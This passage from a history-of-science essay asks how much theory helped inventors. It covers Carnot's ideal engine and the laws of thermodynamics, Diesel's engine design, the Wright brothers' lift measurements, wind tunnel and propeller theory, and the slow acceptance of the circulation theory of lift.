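Cornish engines improved little after about 1846. This gives some support to Mokyr's view that invention without understanding eventually stalls, although the engines had by then been improving for thirty-five years. The recession in Cornish copper mining came only after the 1850s, so it may explain why the average duty then slowly fell, but not why progress had slowed earlier.

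### Carnot's ideal engine

In the 1810s a French scientific journal regularly reprinted the Cornish reports, so French readers knew that some engines used far less fuel than others. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how far such savings could go.

He reasoned that heat is wasted whenever it passes directly from a hot body to a colder one, because an engine placed between them could have done work. The best possible engine would therefore never bring together two bodies at noticeably different temperatures. Carnot imagined a cylinder of gas going through four stages:

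1. The gas expands while touching the hot body, and takes in heat without changing temperature.
2. The cylinder is insulated, and the gas expands further until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The piston compresses the gas while it touches the cold body, and the gas gives up heat.
4. With the cylinder insulated again, the piston compresses the gas until it is as hot as it was at the start.

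Every stage can also run backwards, so the engine can use work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Carnot argued that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible engine working between the same temperatures. Suppose a reversible engine does 30 units of work when 100 units of heat pass through it, and somebody claims to have an engine that does 40. The second engine could use 30 of its units to drive the reversible one backwards, which would return all the heat to the hot body and leave 10 units of work to spare. The pair could repeat this forever, producing work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. For the same reason, any two reversible engines working between the same temperatures must be equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or anything else.

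Nobody can build this engine, and one that came close to the ideal would produce almost no power, because heat flows very slowly between bodies at almost the same temperature. The ideal was useful as a standard for judging real engines.

Carnot's example assumes that all 100 units of heat reach the cold body, because caloric was thought to be indestructible. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Exploring the Science and History of Thermodynamics*, Carnot never accepted the conservation of energy. This is true of his book, but in private notes that his brother published in 1878, he gave up caloric and concluded that heat and work can be turned into each other.

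### The two laws and the limit on efficiency

In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. He found that about 772 foot-pounds of work always warmed a pound of water by 1 °F. If work could become heat at a fixed rate, heat could presumably become work at the same rate, so some of the heat entering an engine must become work instead of leaving as heat.

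Lord Kelvin admired Carnot's argument but could not at first reconcile it with Joule's results. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius reconciled the two in 1850. He kept Carnot's conclusion that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, but dropped the assumption that heat passes through an engine undiminished.

With this correction, the ideal engine takes in 100 units of heat, turns 30 into work and gives 70 to the cold body. The supposedly better engine turns 40 into work and gives 60 to the cold body. If the better engine drives the ideal one backwards, the hot body gets back all its heat, the cold body loses 10 units overall, and 10 units of work are left over. This no longer creates energy from nothing, but it would allow a ship to power itself by cooling the sea, with no need for anything colder.

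Clausius and Kelvin based thermodynamics on two laws. The first is that energy is conserved when heat becomes work or work becomes heat. The second, in Clausius's version, is that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Kelvin's version, of 1851, rules out a ship powered only by heat drawn from the sea. Rankine reached many of the same results from his theory of molecular vortices, and he taught them to engineers in his 1859 manual on the steam engine.

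Kelvin also worked out a temperature scale on which the heat an ideal engine takes in and the heat it gives out are in proportion to the two temperatures. It starts at absolute zero, about −273 °C. The share of heat that an ideal engine turns into work is then:

greatest efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Watt's engine used steam at about 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at about 38 °C (311 K), so its efficiency could not exceed 1 − 311 ÷ 373, or about 17 per cent. The table gives approximate limits for other engines, along with their efficiencies as estimated from their duty.

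| Engine | Temperatures | Limit | Duty | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, 1769 average | 100 °C and 80 °C | 5% | 5.6 million | 0.6% |
| Newcomen type, improved by Smeaton, 1772 | 100 °C and 80 °C | 5% | 9.5 million | 0.9% |
| Watt | 100 °C and 38 °C | 17% | 18–26 million | 2–3% |
| Best Cornish, 1840s | 150 °C and 38 °C | 26% | Over 100 million | 10% |

The last column accounts for heat lost up the chimney and work lost to friction, so the cylinders themselves performed rather better than it shows. The figure of 5.6 million comes from Smeaton's survey of fifteen engines at Newcastle, which Pole reports.

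Watt and the Cornish engineers had raised the limit on efficiency and brought their engines closer to it. Watt's separate condenser lowered the cold temperature and high-pressure steam raised the hot one, which together raised the limit about fivefold. The engines went from achieving about a tenth of the limit to more than a third. The engineers did this without the formula, but they could not have known how much further improvement was possible.

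It also shows why steam engines would become difficult to improve. To boil water at 300 °C, a boiler has to withstand about 85 times atmospheric pressure, and even then the engine can turn at most 46 per cent of the heat into work.

### Giffard's injector

A boiler needs a steady supply of water, which must be forced in against the pressure of the steam. In 1858 the French engineer Henri Giffard introduced an injector that did this with a jet of steam from the same boiler instead of a moving pump. It seemed impossible, since the steam would have to push water into a vessel at the same pressure and also overcome friction. Many people suspected perpetual motion, and *Applications of the Giffard Injector*, in Scientific American, called the device an "anomaly in mechanics".

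The steam passes through a nozzle, where it expands and speeds up. It then meets cold water in a tapering tube, condenses, and transfers its momentum to the water. The resulting jet of water slows down in a widening tube, where its pressure rises above that of the boiler and pushes open a valve.

If the boiler is at seven atmospheres above the outside pressure, water needs a speed of about 37 metres a second to enter it. Steam from that boiler can leave a good nozzle at over 800 metres a second. If one kilogram of steam at 840 metres a second mixes with 12 kilograms of slow-moving water, conservation of momentum gives the mixture a speed of 840 ÷ 13, or about 65 metres a second, which is enough to enter the boiler even after substantial losses.

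The energy comes from the steam's heat. In this example the steam brings in more than 2,500 kilojoules, and forcing the 13 kilograms of water into the boiler takes only about 9 kilojoules. Nearly all the rest warms the water, which carries the heat back into the boiler. The injector would be a very poor engine for driving a mill, but it wastes little heat when feeding a boiler.

Gaukroger's example is therefore weaker than it looks. The injector surprised physicists, but the laws needed to explain it had been published several years earlier. Many engineers and scientists evidently had not learned to think of steam as a source of energy and were still comparing pressures. Some of the injector's parts also predated it. The magazine Farm Collector traces the combining and delivery tubes to an apparatus for raising water with a steam jet, which a French marquis patented in 1818, although he was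 not trying to feed a boiler.

### Diesel's rational engine

Rudolf Diesel began with the theory. In 1878, as a student in Munich, he heard the engineer Carl von Linde explain that a steam engine turned only 6 to 10 per cent of the heat in its fuel into useful work. Linde also said that a gas expanding at a constant temperature turns all the heat supplied to it into work. In *Die Entstehung des Dieselmotors* (1913), Diesel recalls writing in the margin of his notes that he should study whether this could be done in practice.

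After several years of experiments with ammonia vapour, Diesel published a design in 1893 for a "rational heat motor" based on Carnot's cycle. The piston would compress air to 200 atmospheres or more, and fuel would then burn gradually while the gas expanded, so that the temperature stayed constant. He calculated a theoretical efficiency of 73 per cent and expected about 50 per cent in practice. According to *The Diesel Engine*, an early engineering paper, the design called for far more air than the fuel needed, to keep the cylinder cool enough to run without a water jacket.

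This engine, designed around Carnot's cycle, would not have worked. The cycle makes the best use of heat, but it produces little more work than compression requires. Suppose the gas does 100 units of work on the piston and compression takes back 80. If friction takes a tenth of the work in each direction, it uses up 18 of the remaining 20 units and leaves 2. With the same friction, an engine that needed only 40 units for compression would have 46 left. The engineer Otto Köhler had warned in 1887 that friction would keep a Carnot-cycle engine from working. Early gas turbines had a similar problem.

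Diesel realised within months that he had to change the design. He still planned to compress air by itself and add the fuel gradually, but he gave up burning the fuel at a constant temperature and chose a compression of 30 to 35 atmospheres. Compressing air at 20 °C to 32 atmospheres without heat loss multiplies its absolute temperature by 32^0.286, or about 2.7, which takes it to over 500 °C. Fuel sprayed into air this hot ignites without a spark.

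| | Design of 1893 | Engine of 1897 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 200–300 atmospheres, partly at constant temperature | About 30–35 atmospheres, without deliberate cooling |
| Combustion | At constant temperature | At roughly constant pressure, with the temperature rising |
| Air for each kilogram of fuel | About 100 kilograms | Much less |
| Cooling | None | Water |
| Efficiency | 73% in theory, about 50% expected | About 26% at the shaft |

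Diesel and the Augsburg engine works began testing in the summer of 1893 and needed more than three years to produce a satisfactory engine. In the official test of February 1897, the engine delivered nearly 18 horsepower and burned 238 grams of kerosene per horsepower-hour. Its efficiency was about half what Diesel had hoped for, but far better than that of the steam engines Linde had described. Early copies built by other firms often broke down.

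Diesel later wrote that science was "merely an aid to searching and testing, not the creator of the idea", and said he did not know how he got the idea of replacing ammonia with hot compressed air. His account needs some caution, because he had patents to protect and good reason to treat constant-temperature combustion as a detail he could drop. But it is hard to imagine him working towards such high compression without Carnot's theory. Ordinary gas engines of the time ran well at much lower pressures, and 5 to 15 atmospheres would have been enough in a warm engine just to make the fuel ignite by itself.

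### What builders gained from the theory

Thermodynamics helped engineers avoid some mistakes, but only if they understood it properly. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024), drawing on the historian Lynwood Bryant, describes inventors who had learned that boiling water takes a great deal of heat and assumed that this heat was wasted. They built engines that used ether, alcohol or ammonia instead. Carnot had already shown that changing the fluid could not raise the limit on efficiency.

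He had also pointed out that air, unlike steam, can be heated by burning fuel inside it, so the heat doesn't have to pass through a metal wall, which weakens if it gets too hot. *Twilight of the Steam Age* says thermodynamics gave inventors a new reason to pursue internal combustion after 1850. That may be true of trained engineers, but it is doubtful for the inventors who succeeded first. Étienne Lenoir's gas engine of 1860 closely copied a steam engine, and Nicolaus Otto was a travelling salesman without technical training.

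Otto's engine of 1876 drew in a mixture of gas and air, compressed it, fired it and expelled the exhaust in four strokes of the piston. It succeeded mainly because it compressed the mixture before firing it, though Otto thought it ran smoothly because the fuel lay in layers inside the cylinder. The French engineer Alphonse Beau de Rochas had recommended compression and described the same four strokes in 1862, but he never built an engine. As with Kutta's work on lift, the right idea was already in print, but the successful builder apparently did not use it.

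The theory took decades to become an everyday tool. One aid was a diagram of temperature against entropy, a quantity that rises by the heat supplied divided by the absolute temperature. On this diagram, the area inside an ideal engine's cycle is the heat it turns into work, so an engineer can compare a real engine with the ideal and see where the losses are. Golding, the chief draughtsman of an engineering firm, tried to make the method simple enough for practical engineers in *The Theta-Phi Diagram Practically Applied to Steam, Gas, Oil, and Air Engines*.

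Crawford's claim that engineers need thermodynamics to optimise an engine but not to invent one fits these cases poorly. The Cornish engineers greatly improved their engines without thermodynamics, while Diesel used it to decide what kind of engine to invent. The theory was most useful for questions that testing existing engines could not answer, such as whether another fluid would work better or whether an untried type of engine was worth years of work.

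## How much theory the Wright brothers used

The Wright brothers had no general theory of wings comparable to the theory of heat engines that Rudolf Diesel started from. After Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 to ask for papers on flight, he and Orville learned of a lift formula and several sets of measurements, but of no way to calculate from the physics of air how a new wing would behave.

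### What the brothers could read

The Wright brothers read *Progress in Flying Machines*, Octave Chanute's survey of earlier attempts, and *Experiments in Aerodynamics* by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, who had measured the pressure of air on flat plates. They also read articles by Otto Lilienthal. His results were the most useful for design because he had measured curved surfaces, which lift better than flat ones. For each angle of attack, his table gave the lift as a share of the pressure on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind. The share was 0.545 at 3 degrees, about 0.66 at 5 and about 0.8 at 9.

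Mathematicians had nothing comparable. Their equations for an ideal fluid gave a wing no lift unless circulation was added, and Kutta did not publish his lift calculation until 1902.

In *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn't Fly*, Petroski and Denning (2016) object to the slogan "Aviation. Brought to you by science" on a T-shirt from the magazine *Science*. They write that the brothers received "little of value" from the Smithsonian. The Wrights themselves spoke better of their reading, saying it had given them a good general understanding and saved them from hopeless lines of work. But they came to distrust the numbers in it, and they thought many of Langley's conclusions about small angles were little better than guesswork.

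The Wrights had trusted the numbers at first because they expected the difficulty to lie elsewhere. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a talk to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright said that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that the great unsolved problem was balancing and steering. He wanted to practise for hours at a time in a glider tethered like a kite in a steady wind, so he needed to know how large to make the wings.

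### The lift formula and the 1901 glider

The brothers calculated lift by multiplying four quantities:

lift = c × k × A × V²

Here A is the wing area in square feet, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, c is Lilienthal's figure for the angle of attack, and k is Smeaton's coefficient. This coefficient is the pressure in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing a one-mile-per-hour wind, and its usual value was 0.005. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*, people other than Smeaton derived this number from his 1759 paper on water wheels and windmills.

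NASA writes that the brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of 5 degrees. The glider had 308 square feet of surface, so the formula gives:

0.66 × 0.005 × 308 × 15² ≈ 229 pounds

With a coefficient of 0.0033, which is close to the modern value, it gives:

0.66 × 0.0033 × 308 × 15² ≈ 151 pounds

NASA's figures are probably rounded, since even the first result falls short of 250 pounds. Wilbur's own figures were 240 pounds, 17 miles per hour and 3 degrees. The formula gives 243 pounds for these figures with the old coefficient of 0.005 and 160 pounds with the new one, so he had evidently used the old one.

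The real glider did much worse than either calculation. At 3 degrees, a wind of 17 miles per hour would not lift even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds. In the printed version of his talk, Wright suggested four causes. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20 per cent too large, Lilienthal's figure for 3 degrees was nearly 50 per cent too large, and the upper and lower wings interfered with each other. The first three would be enough to bring the expected lift down to about the weight of the empty glider:

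243 ÷ (1.15² × 1.2 × 1.5) ≈ 102 pounds

A century later, Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues (2002), in *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider*, measured the lift of a full-size replica in a wind tunnel. Their results imply that the glider would lift only about 47 pounds at 5 degrees in a 15-mph wind. The original calculation was therefore 182 pounds too high, and correcting Smeaton's coefficient accounts for only 78 pounds of that error.

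Much of the remaining error came from the shape of the wings, which were short for their width. A gap in the lower wing, which helped the pilot take off, made that wing act like two even shorter ones. The replica may exaggerate the shortfall a little, because it had the extra wires that the brothers used to flatten the wings partway through their 1901 tests.

### Where the better coefficient came from

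NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests* credits the Wrights' kite and glider experiments with revealing the error in Smeaton's coefficient. In the popular story, they discovered it with their wind tunnel. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives this impression when it writes that by mid-December 1901, after weeks of tunnel tests, the brothers had found Lilienthal's tables largely correct and Smeaton's coefficient wrong.

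Neither kind of test alone could have identified the error. A glider's lift depends on c multiplied by k, so if a glider lifts too little, either number may be too large. The tunnel instruments measured only c.

Wilbur's letters show that he took the better value from other people's publications. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (26 September 1901), written before he had carried out any of the tests in Dayton, he mentioned that Langley and the US Weather Bureau had both found a coefficient of only about 0.0032.

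He did not adopt the lower value at once, because it made Lilienthal's flights look impossible. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1901), written the day before, Chanute had applied the formula to a glide that Lilienthal had reportedly made in calm air at about 20 miles per hour. With a coefficient of 0.005, the formula gave a lift of 241 pounds, enough to carry Lilienthal and his machine, which together weighed 220. With 0.0032 it would have given about 155.

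On 6 October Wilbur Wright told Chanute that he had rechecked the Kitty Hawk results and traced an error to Smeaton's figure of 0.005. Langley's values were about 66 per cent of Smeaton's, or 0.0033, and the Weather Bureau and the English experimenter William Dines had found much the same. Wilbur saw no good reason to use anything larger. He decided that the report of Lilienthal's glide was not credible if the air had really been still.

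Chanute suspected that both values might be right, the larger one for wind blowing on a stationary surface and the smaller one for a surface moving through still air. Wright replied on 16 October that he saw no theoretical reason for a difference. He thought outdoor measurements came out too high for practical reasons. A sudden gust, for instance, swings an instrument's pointer past its proper position, while the wind dies away too slowly to cause an equal error in the other direction.

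The gliders' poor lift gave the brothers a reason to doubt the published numbers, and their measurements gave them something to check figures against. In the same letter, Wilbur reported that 0.0033, combined with lift figures from his first indoor instrument, agreed very well with what they had observed at Kitty Hawk.

The close match with the modern value, which NASA calculates as 0.00327, was partly luck. By mid-October Wilbur considered the Weather Bureau's estimate the best available, and for true wind speeds that was 0.004. He kept 0.0033 for use with the speeds that the brothers' gauge showed, because the gauge read about 10 per cent too high at 20 miles per hour:

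0.004 ÷ 1.1² ≈ 0.0033

Several experimenters had measured a coefficient lower than 0.005 before the Wrights built a glider, but designers of flying machines went on using 0.005. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission is therefore wrong that the old coefficient had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years.

### The bicycle test

Wilbur wanted to test Lilienthal's table without having to know either the wind speed or Smeaton's coefficient. He realised that he could do this by putting a wing and a flat plate in the same wind. The lift of the wing is c × k × A × V², and the pressure on a plate of area B is k × B × V². Dividing the first by the second gives:

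lift ÷ pressure on the plate = c × A ÷ B

Both k and V have disappeared, so the experimenter needs to know only the two areas.

The brothers mounted a bicycle wheel horizontally in front of a bicycle, leaving it free to turn. The wheel carried a curved surface of one square foot and a flat plate of two-thirds of a square foot, with the plate facing the wind. The lift of the curved surface pushed the wheel one way, and the pressure on the plate pushed it the other. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should balance when the curved surface was at an angle of 5 degrees.

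The Wrights rode at 12 to 15 miles per hour in almost calm air, first with the slight breeze on one side and then on the other. The curved surface needed an angle of 18 degrees and a flat surface of the same size needed 24, so the curve was better but seemed far worse than Lilienthal had claimed.

Wilbur told Chanute that Lilienthal's table was "very seriously in error". He had changed his mind by 16 October, when the first measurements from a better instrument suggested that the table was much more accurate than the brothers had thought. The bicycle had given poor results at small angles, where the forces were slight compared with the weight of the apparatus and a wobble of a degree or two made a large difference.

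### The wind tunnel and its balances

The brothers got steadier air indoors. They used a fan, driven by their workshop's small gas engine, to blow air through a long wooden box with a window in the top. The fan made the air swirl, and NASA reports that they spent nearly a month finding a way to straighten the flow. They made the model wings from sheet steel.

The Wright brothers built one balance to measure lift and another to compare drag with lift, using old hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire. The lift balance had two sets of swinging arms on the same upright pivots. The upper arms held the model wing, and the lower arms held a flat plate, which the brothers later replaced with four metal strips.

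When the fan started, the wing's lift pushed sideways and turned the pivots. This swung the plate round until the wind pressing on it stopped the movement. The upper arms gripped the pivots only by friction, so the operator could turn them back until they pointed straight downwind and stayed there. In that position the wing's drag pulled along the arms and had no turning effect. If each arm has length r and the plate has swung through an angle θ, then:

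lift × r = pressure on the plate × r × sin θ

For a wing and plate of equal area, c is therefore the sine of the angle on the scale. A reading of 30 degrees would mean that the wing's lift was half the pressure on the plate, at any fan speed.

The arms of the other balance, which *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* calls the drift balance, swung until they lined up with the total force on the wing. The tangent of the angle between this force and a line perpendicular to the wind is the drag divided by the lift. At an angle of 6 degrees, the lift would be about 9.5 times the drag.

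Sources disagree about how many wing shapes the brothers tested. NASA gives between 100 and 200 in quick trials and about 30 in detail. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* gives more than 200 in the trials, then 45 detailed tests in one passage and 57 in another. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models in the formal tests, and the brothers themselves wrote of nearly 50 surfaces. Some of the disagreement may come from the pairs and triplets of wings that they tested together. In the detailed tests, the brothers used parameter variation, which means changing features of a design systematically and measuring the effects.

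### What they found

A wing's aspect ratio, its span divided by its width from front to back, turned out to be one of two especially important features. At the small angles used in flight, a long, narrow wing gives more lift than a short, wide one of the same area, and less drag for the same lift.

The other was camber, the depth of the wing's curve compared with its width. In an early trial, a camber of about one in nine gave the greatest advantage in lift over a flat plate. But a deep curve also causes more drag, and Wilbur had already explained in Chicago that a glider's angle of descent depends only on the ratio of lift to drag.

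| | 1901 glider | 1902 glider |
|---|---|---|
| Span and width of wings | 22 by 6.5 feet | 32 by 5 feet |
| Aspect ratio | About 3.4 | About 6.4 |
| Camber | 1 in 12 as first built | 1 in 25 |
| Longest glides | 389 feet | Over 600 feet |

The figure for the 1902 machine's camber comes from a later letter in which Wright corrected a French article that had given it as 1 in 20.

The brothers doubted their own measurements when a square plate seemed to receive more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to everyone else's figures. They checked this with a weathervane made of two plates joined at an angle of 80 degrees. When such a vane points straight into the wind, each plate meets the air at 40 degrees. If the vane turns slightly, so that the angles become 39 and 41, the plate at the smaller angle should receive more pressure and push the vane further round, until the plates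 stand at about 30 and 50 degrees. An ordinary vane would swing back. Wright and Wright reported that theirs turned away from the wind, as their tables implied.

The 1902 glider was much better than the 1901 one. It flew in winds of up to 36 miles per hour, and in the autumn of 1903 it stayed up for more than a minute at a time. The improvement came partly from the new wings and partly from better steering. The 1901 glider sometimes turned the opposite way from what the pilot intended, and Kochersberger and colleagues found the same fault when they simulated its flight from their measurements. In 1902 the Wrights fixed this by adding a rudder that moved as the wings twisted.

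### A theory of the propeller

The brothers' wing tables were not enough by themselves to design a propeller, because each part of a blade meets the air at a different speed and angle. Suppose a propeller 8.5 feet across, the size the Wrights used, turns 5.5 times a second on an aircraft moving at 44 feet a second (30 miles per hour). The tip moves round its circle at:

π × 8.5 × 5.5 ≈ 147 feet a second

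The tip also moves forward at 44 feet a second, so its spiral path slopes forward at about 17 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 44 ÷ 147. Halfway along the blade, the speed round the circle is half as great, so the slope is about 31 degrees. If the blade works best at an angle of attack of 4 degrees, the maker has to twist it so that it is set at 21 degrees at the tip and 35 degrees halfway along.

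The air's own movement is harder to allow for. A propeller produces thrust by speeding up the air that passes through it. The faster flow changes the angle of attack, which changes the thrust, which changes the speed of the flow. The Wrights complained that with everything moving at once, they could not find a place to start. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, remembered them shouting at each other.

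According to *Propellers-R-Us*, the finished propellers were within 1 per cent of the efficiency the brothers had predicted. This figure is less reliable than those from Durand and Lesley's later tests at Stanford, because the Wrights' wind tunnel was far too small for a propeller of this size.

Theories of propellers existed, but the brothers had found none to borrow from marine engineers. Corson, a researcher at the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, writes that boats had screw propellers by 1836. He dates the scientific study of propellers to 1865, when Rankine related thrust to the speed that a propeller gives to the water. In 1878 William Froude analysed the blade as a series of short pieces, each with its own speed and angle. Corson writes that the next major advance came in about 1915.

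Practice therefore came before theory in the history of the propeller, although the Wrights worked out a theory before they built their own propellers. There is no sign that they had read the British engineers Rankine or Froude, and they apparently rediscovered much of what the two men had published a generation earlier.

### Craft, engineering science or science

The brothers used the least theory in balancing and steering the machine. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, praises them as the first aeronautical engineers but notes that neither they nor any other inventor of the time wrote down an equation for the forces that tip an aircraft's nose up or down. The Wrights put the small horizontal control surface in front of the wings, which made their aircraft unstable, and they learned to control the aircraft by flying them.

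This lack of theory slowed them down. In 1904 they tried to stop their machine from pitching up and down by moving the engine back, which made it less stable. They later carried as much as 70 pounds of ballast at the front. By then George Bryan and W. E. Williams had published a correct analysis of stability, but aircraft builders did not know about it.

Petroski and Denning are right that nobody could have deduced an aeroplane from the physics of 1899. The Wrights are good evidence that inventors did not need a theory of lift to invent the aeroplane. But earlier experimenters had given them the lift formula, a better value for Smeaton's coefficient and the knowledge that curved wings work better. Some of these experimenters were scientists, including the astronomer Langley.

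Steering was largely a craft, which the brothers learned by watching birds and practising in gliders. The wings and propellers are better examples of engineering science. The brothers measured what a designer needed to know and recorded the results in a form they could use for machines of other sizes. They developed a theory of propellers when they could not run a long series of trials.

The weathervane test would count as science by almost anyone's standard, since the Wright brothers predicted a surprising effect from their measurements and then looked for it. But they did not try to explain why long, narrow wings work better than short, wide ones, or why a curved surface produces lift.

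## The circulation theory of lift and its slow acceptance

In 1903, few scientists could have told the Wright brothers why a curved wing produces lift. *Why airplanes fly* (Schatzberg, 2013) reports that existing theories predicted either no lift or far less than real wings produced. The main ideas of the modern theory were in print by 1907, but leading British experts did not accept them until the mid-1920s.

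### Why an ideal fluid gives no drag and no lift

In 1745 Leonhard Euler tried to calculate the force of a stream on a stationary body. He followed a thin thread of fluid round the body and added up the forces needed to bend it and change its speed. If the thread regained its original direction and speed behind the body, the total came to zero. Euler thought this absurd for air and water, so he stopped adding partway round. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) describes how Jean le Rond d'Alembert accepted the result as a paradox in 1768, though only for bodies with matching front and back halves. In 1846 Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant extended it to bodies of any shape and suggested that it arose because the mathematics left out friction.

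The result follows from the conservation of energy. A body that meets drag does work on the fluid as it moves. In an ideal fluid, friction cannot turn that work into heat, and a smooth, steady flow does not carry it away. The work and the drag must therefore both be zero.

An ideal fluid flowing past an airship pushes back on the nose, then closes in behind the tail and pushes forward just as hard, so the two forces cancel. Sayers (1923), in *Vorticism in Aeronautics*, a series of articles for The Aeroplane, compared the calculated pressures on a model airship with measured ones. They agreed closely except at the tail, where the real air pushed forward less. That small difference, together with surface friction, accounts for the airship's drag.

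Lift acts at right angles to the motion and does no work, so the energy argument does not rule it out. But the simplest ideal flow past a tilted plate gives no lift either. The stream divides on the underside near the front edge and rejoins on the upper side near the back edge. Pressure is high at both places, so the fluid pushes the front of the plate up and the back down, which turns the plate without holding it up.

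British physicists knew one way to avoid this problem. George Stokes had suggested in 1847 that the flow might break away from a body, and Hermann von Helmholtz and Gustav Kirchhoff developed the idea. In this discontinuous flow, the stream leaves both edges of a tilted plate and encloses a wake of nearly stagnant air behind it. The pressure in the wake is lower than the pressure in front, so the plate has both lift and drag. Lord Rayleigh, a Cambridge physicist, calculated the force on a tilted plate in 1876.

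### Lanchester's rising air

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who later built cars, began his work on lift in 1892 by considering how the air moved rather than by using equations. He first treated a wing as a device that throws air downwards. Samuel Langley had found that two plates, each 15 inches by 4, did not reduce each other's lift when one was four inches above the other. Lanchester inferred that each plate deflected a layer of air no more than about four inches deep. But turning that much air downwards through the angle of the plate would produce only about half the measured lift.

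Lanchester concluded that the air must already be rising when it reaches the wing. The wing gets part of its lift by stopping this upward motion and part by driving the air down. If the wing were infinitely long, the air behind it would then lose its downward motion, and a frictionless wing would need no power to stay up. He compared the wing to something riding on a wave that travels with it. On a real wing, some air escapes around the tips, which wastes energy, and a long, narrow wing wastes less.

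Lanchester wrote in *Aerodynamics* (1907) that he had arrived at an arched wing section purely from theory. In 1894 he tested models with such wings, which had a span thirteen times their width. Theory came before the device in this case, but the devices were models and the theory was mostly qualitative. Horatio Phillips had patented arched sections ten years before those tests, and Otto Lilienthal was already flying with them by 1894.

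The Physical Society of London rejected Lanchester's paper in 1897. By the time he published his book ten years later, he had recast the theory in terms of circulation, which is consistent with air rising in front of a wing and sinking behind it. He argued that a moving body experiences a sideways force if and only if there is circulation around it.

Cummings (2025) collects several explanations for why so few people listened to Lanchester in *Frederick W. Lanchester and Aerodynamics*. Lanchester invented his own vocabulary, including "peripteral motion" for the flow round a wing, and gave far less mathematics than Kutta or the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski. Ludwig Prandtl said in 1927 that he and his colleagues had understood Lanchester at once only because they were working on similar lines. Snobbery towards a car engineer may also have contributed, though Cummings finds limited evidence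 for it.

Practical aviators were no more receptive. Lanchester visited Wilbur Wright in France in 1908 and later sent him a lecture. Wright answered that they disagreed too much for discussion to be useful, and that he would "let the truth make itself apparent in actual practice".

### How to calculate the lift

In 1902 Kutta calculated the lift of a thin plate curved into a circular arc. His flow had circulation in it, although he did not present a general theory of circulation. The calculation gave lift even when the line joining the plate's edges was parallel to the wind, as Lilienthal had found with real curved surfaces. For a shallow arc, the curve adds as much lift as tilting a flat plate by twice the arc's depth divided by its width, in radians. An arc with a depth of 1/25 of its width, like the wings of the Wrights' 1902 glider, therefore has the same lift at zero degrees as a flat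 plate at about 4.6 degrees.

Joukowski published the general rule in 1906:

lift per metre of span = ρ × V × Γ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed of the wing and Γ is the circulation. To find Γ, one goes once around the wing in short steps, multiplies the length of each step by the speed of the air along it, and adds the results. The speed counts as negative where the air moves against the direction of the steps.

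A thin wing of width c shows why the rule works. Suppose the air passes over the top at V + u and underneath at V − u. Going back along the top and forward along the bottom gives:

Γ = (V + u) × c − (V − u) × c = 2uc

Faster air has lower pressure. By Bernoulli's equation, the difference in pressure between the two surfaces is:

½ρ(V + u)² − ½ρ(V − u)² = 2ρVu

Multiplying the pressure difference by the width c gives a lift of 2ρVuc per metre of span, which equals ρVΓ. Joukowski proved that this formula holds for sections of any shape.

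Calculating lift from the rule requires knowing the circulation, but the equations of an ideal fluid allow any value. The flow at the trailing edge determines the right one. Without circulation, air from under the wing would have to turn around this sharp edge to reach the upper surface, and its speed at the edge would be infinite. Adding circulation opposes this movement, and only one value lets the streams from above and below leave the edge smoothly together. The requirement that they do so is now called the Kutta condition.

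For a flat plate the condition gives Γ = π × c × V × sin α, where α is the angle of attack. Take a plate that measures 2 metres from front to back, at 5 degrees in a wind of 20 metres a second, with air weighing 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre:

Γ = π × 2 × 20 × sin 5° ≈ 10.95 square metres a second

lift = 1.2 × 20 × 10.95 ≈ 263 newtons per metre of span

Each metre of the plate could support about 27 kilograms. From Γ = 2uc, u averages about 2.7 metres a second, so the air moves at roughly 22.7 metres a second above the plate and 17.3 below.

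Rayleigh's formula for discontinuous flow gives the force on each square metre of the same plate as:

ρ × V² × π sin α ÷ (4 + π sin α) ≈ 31 newtons

| Theory | Lift per metre of span |
|---|---|
| Ideal fluid without circulation | 0 |
| Discontinuous flow | 61 newtons |
| Circulation with the Kutta condition | 263 newtons |

At small angles, the circulation theory gives a little over four times as much lift as Rayleigh's. Thin wings that span a wind tunnel from wall to wall produce lift fairly close to the higher figure until they near the stall.

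The theory still could not account for drag, and because it assumed that the air always follows the wing, it could not predict a stall. It also relied on the Kutta condition, an extra assumption justified mainly by its results, and specialists still argue about the condition's basis. *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"* (2026) defends a theory that derives the condition for sharp edges from a more general principle and also covers rounded edges, where the condition does not apply.

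### Cambridge and Göttingen

In the fullest history of the dispute, *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, the sociologist of science David Bloor (2011) asks why British experts resisted the circulation theory for more than a decade after discovering that their own theory failed. The government had set up an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1909, with Rayleigh as its president. Many of its scientists had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and they first tried to explain lift by discontinuous flow.

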